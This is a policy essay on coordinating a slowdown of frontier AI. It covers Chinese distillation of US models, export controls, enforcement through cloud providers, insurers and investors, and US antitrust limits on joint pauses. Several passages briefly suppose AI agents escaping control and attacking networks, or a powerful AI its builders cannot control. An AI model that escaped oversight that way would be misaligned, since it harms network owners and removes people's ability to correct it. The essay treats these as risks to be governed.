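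Chinese companies also use chips outside China. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports that China will have remote access to the equivalent of 1 million H100s in foreign clouds in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times the capacity of the Horinger site and not far short of that of Colossus 2. Rented chips could therefore be a good part of why Chinese models stay so close, and a government can cut off access to them more easily than to chips already installed in China.

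### Distillation and the dispute over its weight

A developer that distills another company's model is free-riding on its research, because it pays for the model's answers but not for the experiments behind them. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to teams short of computing power because they can use the result of a single expensive query repeatedly. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages and used these to train an Alibaba model further. The researchers warned that too much distillation would leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

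In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made the strongest official claim so far about the scale of distillation. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), they allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, often through intermediaries that hide where requests come from. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' strategy and say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on data from Claude Fable 5.

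China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article for the state-owned Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) add that the agencies provided no evidence. The advisory does contain little evidence that outsiders can check, and one detail looks wrong. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September.

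Chinese companies almost certainly distil American models, since their own researchers have published papers about it. Accounts differ on how much it contributes. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The timing is inconclusive. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the Washington think tank SCSP, cites Anthropic's allegation that four Chinese companies made more than 44.8 million exchanges with Claude. It also shows the US lead on Epoch AI's capability index shrinking from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then growing to about 9 by November 2025. If distillation were the main cause of the narrowing, the gap should have kept shrinking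 in 2025, when more companies were allegedly doing it, unless American developers sped up even more. SCSP cautions that such data cannot distinguish the effects of Chinese engineering from those of copying. The share in the lead calculation could plausibly be 25 or 50 percent, which would give 16 or 24 months, respectively, for a six-month lead.

### "If we slow, China wins"

Treasury Secretary Bessent objected to a pause on the grounds that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. His objection holds only if Chinese developers would not slow down too, they are close enough to get ahead, the United States has no other way to hold its lead, and a Chinese lead would be worse than the dangers of racing.

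China would probably carry on developing AI if Americans organised a slowdown alone. But Chinese developers share some of the risks. An escaped agent can attack networks in Shanghai as easily as in San Francisco, and the Chinese government has its own reasons to dislike software it can't control. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a Chinese industry alliance's safety commitments, which covered red-teaming and safety teams. Chen Deli, a senior DeepSeek researcher, told a conference in November 2025 that AI could seriously harm society and that technology companies should help protect people from it.

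Chinese officials have also talked about cooperation. Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025. When American officials complained about distillation at talks in Chengdu a year later, their Chinese counterparts said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, according to AsiaOne, but made no concrete commitments. None of these officials promised to slow AI development, so their statements are better evidence that China would discuss safety than that it would slow down.

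Whether Chinese developers are close enough to get ahead depends on how long the slowdown lasts. With a three-month lead, American developers could accept a delay of several weeks and stay ahead, but not a delay of two years. Amodei thinks coordinated pacing could gain time without giving up the American lead, but a three-month lead is far too short for the extra year or two he hopes for unless developers outside the agreement also slow down.

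Export controls are his answer to that problem. Anthropic argues that democracies could have a commanding lead by 2028 if governments tighten controls on chips and disrupt distillation. In Senate testimony, Chhabra (2025) said that China "meaningfully lags only on compute", which makes chips the obvious place to apply pressure. If controls slowed the outsiders by a quarter, developers with a six-month lead could work at half speed for 24 months, instead of 12, before the outsiders caught up. However, Anthropic would gain commercially from weaker Chinese rivals, and Chinese models have stayed within months of the frontier through four years of chip controls. Controls may also make China less willing to negotiate. Its commerce ministry already accuses the United States of seeking a monopoly over computing power.

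The claim about what a Chinese lead would mean has had the least scrutiny. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks on which capabilities China would lead, by how much and for how long. A few months' advantage in models does not obviously outweigh manufacturing, energy and alliances. Bauschard adds that if AI does become that powerful, it is unclear why the country that built it would still control it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* likewise criticises the assumption that whoever reaches human-level AI first wins everything.

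Whether a slowdown is worthwhile depends partly on how bad a lasting Chinese lead would be compared with a catastrophe. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that racing carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, and that a slowdown halves that risk but adds a 15 percent chance of such a lead. The slowdown is then worthwhile if the lead would be less than two-thirds as bad as the catastrophe. Someone who thinks the two equally bad, as Bessent's remark implies, should prefer to race.

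### Drawing outsiders in and limiting the harm

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, rewarded countries for joining and penalized those that stayed out. Rich members paid into a fund for poorer ones, and members restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members. Every member state of the United Nations has since joined.

Members of an agreement could offer other AI developers safety tools, access to their models or a share of profits in return for joining. In the example with ten developers, the fourth would need more than 6 points to join, and its restraint would be worth 12 points to the three existing members, so they could offer enough and still gain. But once outsiders expect such offers, a member may prefer to leave and wait for one, so the members would need contracts that make leaving expensive.

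A coalition can limit its risk by slowing only while its lead stays above a minimum. If it had a six-month lead, worked at half speed and set a two-month minimum, it would slow for eight months and then match the outsiders' pace. Outsiders would know that catching up ends the slowdown, so they would have less reason to race. Smaller American firms could join early on lighter terms, with the full duties starting only when their models reach an agreed capability. This would place little burden on them and give them the warnings they now miss.

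**Access limits.** The agencies advise American companies to share signs of distillation and to subtly degrade the answers they give to suspected distillers. If a quarter of the outsiders' speed comes from distillation and the companies block all of it, a six-month lead at half speed lasts 24 months, compared with 16 if they block none of it. In practice they would block only some of it, and honest customers might get worse answers by mistake. Chip and cloud suppliers can also apply pressure. Limits on Chinese models inside the United States would do more harm, and nearly 200 American startups have asked the government not to cut off their access to them. Limiting access cannot recall weights already made public, so a coalition also has to prepare for their misuse, for instance by giving its strongest models to defenders first.

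**Deals between states.** Only governments can offer China relief from export controls in return for restraint that inspectors can check. Amodei wants Washington to coordinate with Beijing on safety while keeping those controls, which rules out the most valuable concession it could offer. He welcomes the incident hotline that the two governments agreed to set up in September. A hotline would let one side warn the other about an escaped model within hours, but it would not slow AI development on either side.

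## Enforcement through investors, insurers and computing providers

METR's team inside Anthropic can publish a breach but has no announced power to punish one. Developers could leave the punishment to a company they already depend on, such as one that rents them chips, insures them or finances them. It can hold rivals to a common standard if:

1. developers need what it provides;
2. it can observe whether they comply;
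3. it gains more by enforcing the standard than by looking away;
4. they cannot easily replace it.

The fourth condition largely determines the size of the penalty. If a provider supplies 15 percent of a developer's chips and the developer needs six months to replace them, the developer would lose about 0.9 months of work if it were cut off. A developer that had promised a six-week pause would therefore lose less time by breaking the promise than by pausing. If the provider supplied half the chips, the developer would lose three months by breaking the promise, which is more than it would lose by pausing.

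The table applies the conditions to a developer that rents its computing power and needs outside money.

| | Needed? | Can observe? | Gains from enforcing? | Hard to replace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing provider | Yes | The size and type of work, not its content | Rarely | Yes, while chips are scarce |
| Insurer | Mainly if a law or customers demand cover | Yes, if the policy allows inspections | Yes, if it would pay for the harm | Yes, if few others sell the cover |
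| Investor | Until revenue can pay for growth | What the company reports; more with a board seat | Only if it fears an accident more than a delay | No, if other investors are waiting |

### What a cloud company can see and refuse

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud companies' existing records show how much computing power a job used, and probably whether it was large-scale pretraining or a finished model answering users. Without access to the customer's code and data, a provider can't tell what data a model is being trained on or whether the developer ran a promised safety test. The provider can limit a customer's computing use or close the account, but it can't yet switch off one particular model.

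A provider could therefore enforce a cap on computing power much more easily than a promise about testing. A developer might still split a training run among several providers, so Heim and colleagues suggest that providers share information to catch this.

Later work is more sceptical. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) questions whether monitoring what customers do would be legally and commercially viable at the necessary scale. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that controls at the big cloud companies miss open-weight models, which people can run elsewhere. This gap is a serious problem for controlling how people use AI, but it matters less for an agreement about training, because training a new frontier model still requires an enormous cluster.

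American law doesn't require computing providers to enforce agreements among AI developers. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led to proposed rules that would have made providers report large training runs by foreign customers, but not by American ones. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Computing providers could do more to enforce an agreement if someone else judged whether a developer had broken it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) proposes that developers first publish who can stop a project, and later sign contracts that give an outsider the power to stop it. For example, Anthropic could agree with its cloud companies that they will suspend its research account for 30 days if METR finds that Anthropic broke its 14-day wait. Anthropic would serve customers from a separate account, so that Claude stayed online, and would keep paying for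 the research account during the suspension. The cloud companies would therefore need no expertise in AI safety and would lose no revenue by enforcing the rule.

### Providers that also invest or compete

Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 65 percent of the global cloud market, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. Heim and colleagues warn that such partnerships create "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both companies profit from rapid progress. They recommend extra outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps limits on the partnerships themselves. A provider that competes with its customer has the opposite incentive, to allege breaches that did not happen. Google has both incentives because it invests in Anthropic and also competes with it.

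SpaceX's dealings with Anthropic show that a computing provider can have great power over a developer, but that this power can be poorly suited to enforcing a safety standard. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic was severely short of computing power in early 2026, after planning for tenfold annual growth and seeing eightyfold. In May it rented all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre. Musk then wrote that SpaceX reserved the right to take the computing power back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Fortune (2026) noted that the formal announcement contained no such clause, and the blogger Simon Willison presumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm.

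In *Anthropic and SpaceX*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared the two companies' filings. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion over terms extending into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. If SpaceX cut off Anthropic's access to its chips, losing that income would hurt SpaceX if the chips stood idle. However, SpaceX told the US securities regulator that it could easily find other customers because of the chip shortage. The shortage therefore reduces the income SpaceX would lose from a cut-off, while making the cut-off worse for Anthropic.

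But SpaceX and Anthropic have published no standard for what would count as harm and named no outside judge. SpaceX also makes a competing model, Grok, and Musk has said that SpaceX might want the chips back if computing power "gets super tight", according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. If SpaceX cancelled, Anthropic could not be sure whether the reason was safety or business. Under the ordinary notice terms, neither company can end the arrangement before April 2027.

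Anthropic has suppliers other than SpaceX. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, of which the SpaceX contracts are about 15 percent. The contracts run for different periods, so SpaceX's share of the chips Anthropic is using may be higher. If every large provider adopted the same safety clause, switching providers would not help a developer that broke it. However, a joint decision to refuse a customer raises antitrust problems.

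### How insurance changes conduct

A liability insurer pays when its customer harms someone else, so it has a direct interest in preventing the harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists ways it can do so: charge riskier customers more, make customers pay the first part of any loss, inspect them, require certain precautions as a condition of cover, and refuse claims from those who broke the terms. But insurance also gives a company less reason to be careful, because someone else will pay. Insurance improves safety only if the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect, known as moral hazard.

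Insurers are most likely to get a developer to adopt more safeguards when the developer could not pay for the damage itself. Suppose an AI disaster would cost $1 trillion and a developer could pay at most $150 billion. A safeguard costing $500 million a year would cut the annual chance of disaster from 0.2 to 0.1 percent. This would reduce the developer's own expected loss by only $150 million a year, so the developer would not buy it. An insurer covering the whole loss could reduce the annual premium by about $1 billion, which is more than the safeguard costs.

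No private insurer could sell that policy. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had only about $700 billion of capital at the end of 2024, and they also need it for hurricanes and earthquakes. Insurers also lack reliable data on AI accidents, as EconoFact explains. It cites a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI could not buy enough cover for the lawsuits it might face, and says some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead.

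Insurers continued to pull back from covering AI in 2026. In August they were preparing to exclude AI risks, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). By November, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most customers had not checked their policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects disputes over what the new exclusions cover.

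Excluding AI from an insurance policy can make a company more careful, since it will have to pay for any AI-related damage itself. But an insurer that excludes AI has no reason to inspect how the company uses it, so exclusions remove a possible enforcer.

Anthropic warned in its share prospectus in October that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers are able to cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). It also disclosed that it had promised to compensate other parties without a fixed limit, and that its insurance had not fully covered a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Insurance would therefore probably fall far short of covering a catastrophe.

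### The nuclear precedent

The American nuclear industry also faced losses too large for any one insurer. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped operators' liability and required them to carry insurance. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes how insurers formed a pool so that no single insurer was overexposed. Since 1975, the law has also required every reactor owner in the country to contribute if an accident costs more than the operator's own policy pays. Each owner's contribution is currently capped at roughly $160 million per reactor.

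After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the nuclear industry built two institutions. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams of experts, including staff from other utilities, to each plant about every two years. They spend around two weeks there and give the plant a grade, which is confidential but shared with other chief executives in the industry. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual insurer, owned by its customers, that covers damage to the plants themselves and lost output. Trout reports that NEIL sets premium surcharges based on its inspections, and that these surcharges track INPO's safety index.

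The system was tested at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which the federal regulator shut down in 1987 after discovering that operators had slept on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting the problems fixed. In early 1988 it sent the owner a letter harshly criticising its top management, and the company's chairman and president soon left. INPO's peer pressure worked much better once the regulator had closed the plant.

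Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. Federal regulation also became stricter after Three Mile Island, so the industry's own institutions do not account for the entire decline.

These institutions met all four conditions. Operators needed insurance to keep their licences and had few other places to buy it. INPO's inspectors understood the machinery and could spot problems that an ordinary insurer would have missed. Each owner also stood to pay for the others' accidents, and feared that another meltdown would turn the public against every plant. The title of Joseph Rees's 1994 history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, reflects this mutual dependence.

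Trout had applied the legal part of this precedent to AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). That paper proposed requiring developers to carry insurance and making them liable for certain catastrophes, up to a cap, even when they were not at fault. The 2025 paper adds a legal mandate designed to create one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, for a few large developers. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the company did not fund the research. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also proposes a mutual modelled on NEIL, along with catastrophe bonds to pass some of the risk to financial markets.

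If five developers in a mutual insurer share every loss equally and one of them causes $100 billion of damage, each pays $20 billion. An inspection that lowers one member's annual chance of such an accident by one percentage point would save each of the other four an average of $200 million a year, enough to fund many inspectors. But a careless member pays only a fifth of the damage it causes, so the insurer also has to charge riskier members more.

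Nuclear power is an easier case than AI for two reasons. Most American utilities in the 1980s had regional monopolies, so they could show their plants to one another without losing customers. OpenAI would be much more reluctant to let Google's engineers inspect a training run, so a mutual for AI would need inspectors who don't work for its members. Reactors also change slowly, while AI inspectors would have to assess systems with new abilities every few months. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* adds that insurers may disagree about what counts as an AI incident.

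### Investors' contracts, votes and information

Investors can influence a company through covenants, board seats and disclosure rules. A covenant is a promise in a financing contract, such as a limit on borrowing. If the company breaks it, the investor may be able to withhold money or demand it back. A board seat gives an investor a vote and access to confidential information. A company that sells shares to the public must disclose its main risks, and investors can sue over seriously misleading statements.

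An investor could write a safety covenant that releases the next payment only after an outside audit, but no frontier developer appears to have disclosed one. The clearest known covenant encouraged a change that favoured investors instead. SoftBank agreed in 2025 to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but the total would fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure its business by the end of the year. OpenAI restructured in October, which ended its cap on investors' returns. Money on that scale can change how a developer is organised, so a safety covenant could probably work if investors wanted one.

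Investors also opposed OpenAI's board in November 2023, when Microsoft and the investment firm Thrive Capital pressed for Altman's return, although Microsoft had no seat on the board. The directors had not fired Altman over a particular safety decision, so the episode is weak evidence of whether investors would resist a pause. It does show that investors can help defeat a board that has the legal power to restrain a company.

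Anthropic's investors have less formal power. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its founders together hold 50.1 percent of the vote on ordinary shareholder matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors. Strategic business partners hold most of the non-voting shares. This structure protects management from shareholder pressure, whether shareholders think management is too cautious or too reckless. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, which is enough to do without new investors for some time but only about a sixth of what it has committed to spend on computing.

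Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that investors have valued companies on speed rather than risk, and that long contracts for computing power pressure them to keep going. Anthropic would owe SpaceX about $4.3 billion during a six-week pause, at $3.1 billion a month. Pausing only training would cost less, because the chips could serve customers in the meantime, but a company with such bills will find it hard to stop everything.

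Caution has had no clear effect on how the stock market values AI developers. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value Anthropic less because it has to balance profit against a public mission. In September, Hornstein wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the effect of the slowdown pledges on the planned share sales was unclear. Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its delay in November.

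The best argument that investors encourage caution rests on disclosure. Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its share sale that it had met its own threshold for automated research. It might have announced this anyway, but securities law gave it a strong reason to do so before selling shares. The same documents can also commit a company to speed. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over the work of improving AI.

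### A developer that owns its data centres and funds itself

Meta is nearly independent of investors, insurers and computing providers. Its data centres mainly serve its own products, advertising pays for most of its AI work, and it can absorb all but the largest losses without insurance. Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholder votes, so other investors can sell their shares but cannot overrule him.

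Even so, few companies are entirely self-sufficient in computing power. Meta borrows and rents some of what it uses. Google owns one of the world's largest networks of data centres but also rents capacity from SpaceX, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). A provider that cut off such a company could slow it a little but not stop it.

Enforcement through suppliers would mainly constrain Anthropic and OpenAI, which have already accepted some outside checks. It would hardly affect Meta, whose chief executive opposes a coordinated slowdown, and strict terms from cloud companies could even help Meta catch up.

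A law could close much of this gap. Heim and colleagues want the rules for computing providers to apply to companies that supply themselves, so that a developer cannot avoid the rules by calling its chips internal. Trout would bar developers from meeting an insurance requirement through a pure captive, an insurer that belongs to its only customer. If Congress made insurance from a common mutual a condition of training frontier models, Meta would need the mutual's approval even if it owned all the chips it used.

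## What antitrust law forbids and allows

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade", and competitors are expected to decide independently what to sell, when and at what price. Frontier developers might therefore break antitrust law if they agreed among themselves to all buy insurance from the same mutual insurer and follow its safety rules. They could do this legally if Congress required it.

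The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and customers can bring civil antitrust cases. Customers who win receive three times their loss, and any member of a conspiracy can be made to pay the whole sum. The Justice Department can also prosecute individuals, who face up to ten years in prison, though it usually prosecutes only clear cartel conduct, such as price-fixing.

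### How courts find an agreement

A company that decides on its own to slow down does not break section 1, even if its rivals then do the same. A violation requires an agreement, but the agreement doesn't have to be an explicit promise. Courts look for a conscious commitment to a common scheme.

Courts can infer an agreement from an invitation and the response to it. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, asking them to set a minimum ticket price for later showings of their films. Each letter named all eight, so every distributor knew the others had received the same request. The distributors largely complied. The Supreme Court held that this was enough to establish an agreement, although nobody had proved that the distributors ever discussed the request with one another.

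Similar behaviour by rivals is not enough on its own to show an illegal agreement. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint must contain facts that make an agreement plausible, because rivals facing the same conditions often make the same choice independently. Useful facts include private meetings and conduct that would hurt a company unless its rivals joined in. The stronger AI developers' evidence that slowing down alone would hurt them, the more a simultaneous slowdown looks like an agreement.

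Public statements can count as evidence of an agreement, but they often have an innocent explanation. In October 2008 the head of the airline AirTran told investors that it was ready to charge for a first checked bag but did not want to do so before Delta did. Within three weeks both airlines had announced a $15 fee. Passengers sued in 2009, and the judge let the case go ahead, but they lost in 2017 because the evidence did not show an agreement. An appeals court upheld that result in 2018, about nine years after the suit began. Anthropic's June statement that it expected to slow down if others verifiably did so was conditional in the same way.

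The FTC can also charge a company for an offer to collude that nobody accepts. In 2006 it charged Valassis, a publisher of coupon inserts, over an earnings call in which the company had in effect offered to end a price war with its only rival. Valassis settled. The FTC relied on the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair methods of competition and doesn't require an agreement.

### The per se rule and the rule of reason

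Once there is an agreement, the result depends largely on which of two tests the court applies. Some agreements are illegal per se, meaning the court condemns them without considering their effects or purpose. They include agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a 2025 paper by the lawyer Nicholas Felstead, gives the example of developers that agree on a minimum price so that they can all afford safety research. A court could treat that as ordinary price-fixing. It could also condemn a deal in which one developer serves businesses and another serves consumers.

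Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the competitive benefits. The test has three main steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition in a particular market.
2. The companies show that it also has a competitive benefit, such as a better product.
3. The plaintiff shows that they could have achieved the benefit in a less restrictive way.

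If the plaintiff fails at the third step, the court may still weigh the harm against the benefit, but most cases end before that point. In *The Rule of Reason* (2009), the law professor Michael Carrier found that defendants had won 221 of 222 cases decided under this test over about a decade. A developer is therefore likely to win if its lawyers can get the case judged under this test.

An agreement to develop AI more slowly looks like a limit on output. The companies could argue that courts have little experience with such agreements and should study their effects before condemning them. Courts sometimes accept this argument, but in a 1982 case about doctors' fees, the Supreme Court refused to relax the per se rule merely because judges had little experience with the industry. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football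 because a sports league cannot exist unless competitors agree on some rules, but AI companies can sell AI without agreeing on how fast to develop it.

### Why safety is a weak defence

Even under the rule of reason, companies have little room to argue that competition is dangerous. The National Society of Professional Engineers had an ethical rule that barred its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners when designing buildings and bridges, which could kill people. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected this defence as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

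The Court held that Congress had already chosen competition, so judges could not ask whether competition was good or bad for a particular industry. It did not find that cheap engineering was safe. It also pointed out that cars, drugs, food and many other products can cause serious harm, so an exception for dangerous products would leave little of the law in force. The engineers argued, roughly, that if they competed, they would cut corners and people might die. The main argument for a joint AI slowdown is similar.

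A safety argument can still help a defendant if the agreement makes competition work better. For example, a court could count a common safety test as a competitive benefit if it let customers compare products and choose the safer ones. The court would be much less likely to accept that customers are better off if no company offers a better model for six months.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, suggests that frontier AI may be different in kind, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product. A court might therefore be more lenient towards a monitored pause that begins only when a model fails a test. The argument is reasonable, but harm to third parties is not unique to AI, since a bridge collapse can also hurt people who never hired the engineer. A developer that relied on this argument would need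 the law to change, and would risk triple damages if it lost in court.

### The carmakers who slowed pollution controls

The closest precedent for a joint slowdown also involved technology and public safety. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that since 1953 they had agreed not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. Under the alleged agreement, they shared their patents and none would install a new device before an agreed date.

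According to the complaint, the companies could have fitted a device to control crankcase fumes to their 1962 models nationwide, but they jointly waited until the 1963 models. In 1964 they agreed to tell California that exhaust controls were impossible before the 1967 models. They fitted exhaust controls to the 1966 models after independent firms had developed working devices.

The carmakers denied the charges and settled that autumn. They promised to license patents without charge and not to restrain the development of pollution controls. No court decided whether they had broken the law, so the case has little force as a precedent. But it does show that the government was willing to sue over an agreement about the pace of technology without alleging that the companies had fixed car prices.

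AI developers could object that the carmakers held back a safety technology, whereas a pause would hold back a dangerous one. That difference is strong morally but weaker legally, because in both cases competitors agree on when to sell an improvement that one of them would otherwise have sold earlier. The closest AI equivalent to the carmakers' agreement would be a promise not to adopt an expensive safeguard, such as OpenAI's new monitoring, until every rival was ready to do so.

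### Applying the law to each kind of cooperation

The risk depends much more on what the companies agree to do than on how strongly they believe in safety.

| Cooperation | Likely legal test | What lowers the risk | What raises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat information | Rule of reason | Technical details of an attack | Prices, customers or release dates |
| Joint research | Rule of reason | Members stay free to do their own research and use the results at once | A promise to wait for one another |
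| Common tests | Rule of reason | Objective tests, open to all, that buyers can ignore | Tests designed to exclude a rival |
| Coordinated pause | Perhaps per se | A narrow danger, an independent trigger and a short limit | Fixed dates for all new models |
| Joint refusal to supply | Per se or rule of reason | Each supplier decides alone | Suppliers together control something essential |
| Merger | Clayton Act | Many strong rivals remain | The two leaders combine |

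**Threat information.** Competitors can usually share technical warnings, because a description of an attack does not help them fix prices or limit output. The Justice Department and the FTC took this position on cybersecurity threats in 2014. In 2015 Congress exempted the exchange of cyber threat information from antitrust law, originally for ten years. It later extended the exemption for months at a time, which makes it a poor basis for a long-term agreement. The exemption would probably cover a warning about an attempt to steal model weights. It would be much harder to apply to a discovery that a model can help someone make a biological virus, because that is not a threat to a computer system.

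Acting together on a warning can be riskier for companies than sharing it. In 1925 the Supreme Court allowed cement makers to tell one another about builders who abused their contracts to obtain extra cement. In 1941 it ruled against dress designers who had jointly refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs, and held that the boycott would not be justified even if the copying was unlawful. American developers can therefore probably tell one another what distillation looks like, but they take a much bigger risk if they agree on whom to cut off. This is consistent with the caution that the Frontier Model Forum's director described to Congress.

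**Joint research.** Developers can normally pool money and staff to study how to make models safer. The carmakers' case suggests that such a project becomes legally risky when the partners also agree on when to use the results. If OpenAI and Google discover a better safeguard together, each should be free to introduce it immediately, because agreeing on a shared date would stop them competing to be the safer company.

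**Common tests.** An agreement to use the same test of whether a model can attack a computer network doesn't restrict any developer's output, and it makes results easier to compare. But companies could use a shared test to exclude a rival. In the early 1980s, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, packed a standards meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of the American electrical code. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that antitrust law could reach this conduct. A committee of developers that sell access to their models could write a test that no open-weight model can pass. An outside tester is safer than a rival for unreleased models, because testing them reveals a competitor's plans.

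*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* concludes that most shared testing and incident reporting would probably survive an antitrust challenge. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that existing law allows developers to do more safety work together than the debate about a waiver suggests.

The four versions of a coordinated pause carry very different antitrust risks. A purely voluntary pause involves no agreement, and a pause required by law is not a conspiracy. A contract to pause is the riskiest, because competitors would be promising one another not to develop or sell their products. A pause triggered by a mutual auditor is somewhat easier to defend if the auditor is independent and applies objective tests that leave it little discretion. But Google would still stop work because OpenAI's model had failed a test, and a court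 could treat the auditor as a go-between for an agreement among its clients.

Felstead points out that the features that make a pause work also help to prove that the developers made an agreement. A good scheme has written commitments, notices, inspections and penalties, and a plaintiff would ask for the records of all of them. Developers can still design a pause to do less harm to competition. For example, they could ban one dangerous capability and have the ban end after 30 days unless an outside evaluator finds that the danger remains. This would deprive customers of much less than a general halt to new models.

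Informal approval from a government, even from the White House, would not turn a pause into a legal duty or protect an agreement to slow AI development from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to support petrol prices and had gone along with it. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. Companies can, however, lobby together for a law that would slow them all down, because the Court has held that joint appeals to government generally don't violate the Sherman Act.

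The old promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing with a rival and assist it falls between a voluntary commitment and a contract. If OpenAI only stopped competing, it would be acting alone. But the rival would have to accept its help, and the Charter expects the two companies to settle the details in an agreement. They would then be competitors agreeing that one of them should leave the market.

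Cloud companies take a similar risk if they agree to refuse service to any developer that fails a safety test. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that a trade association had used tests that were not objective to deny its gas burner a seal of approval, and that gas companies refused to supply gas for burners without the seal. The Supreme Court held that this conduct, if proven, was illegal per se. In 1985 the Court limited that rule mainly to groups that have market power or control something competitors need. While chips are scarce, the largest cloud companies may well fit that description.

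The antitrust risk is lower if Anthropic signs separate contracts that let each supplier suspend Anthropic's research account when METR finds a breach. Courts usually judge such agreements between a customer and a supplier under the rule of reason. The risk rises again if each supplier signs only because it knows all the others will.

The Clayton Act prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition. The 2023 federal merger guidelines start with a concentration index, the sum of the squares of all the companies' market shares. Under the guidelines, a merger is presumptively illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 to a level above 1,800. If five developers each have 20 percent of the market, the index is 5 × 20² = 2,000. A merger between two of them would raise it by 2 × 20 × 20 = 800, to 2,800, and so would be presumptively illegal.

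The companies can try to rebut that presumption. A company close to bankruptcy has a defence if no buyer that poses less of a threat to competition will take it over, but a company that is merely losing the race to build AGI does not. The Supreme Court also held in 1963 that a bank merger that harmed competition could not be justified by its possible overall benefits. If a merger passes review, however, the combined company can close both research programmes, whereas two separate companies that agree to slow down may be a cartel.

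### What the research act protects

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress first passed in 1984 and later extended, offers joint researchers some protection. It covers experiments, testing, the exchange of research results and some joint production. Courts must judge covered projects under the rule of reason.

The partners can also limit the damages they might owe by notifying the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing. Customers can then recover only their actual loss instead of three times as much. The agencies publish the partners' names and the general aims of the project. A plaintiff who brings a frivolous case may have to pay the partners' legal fees.

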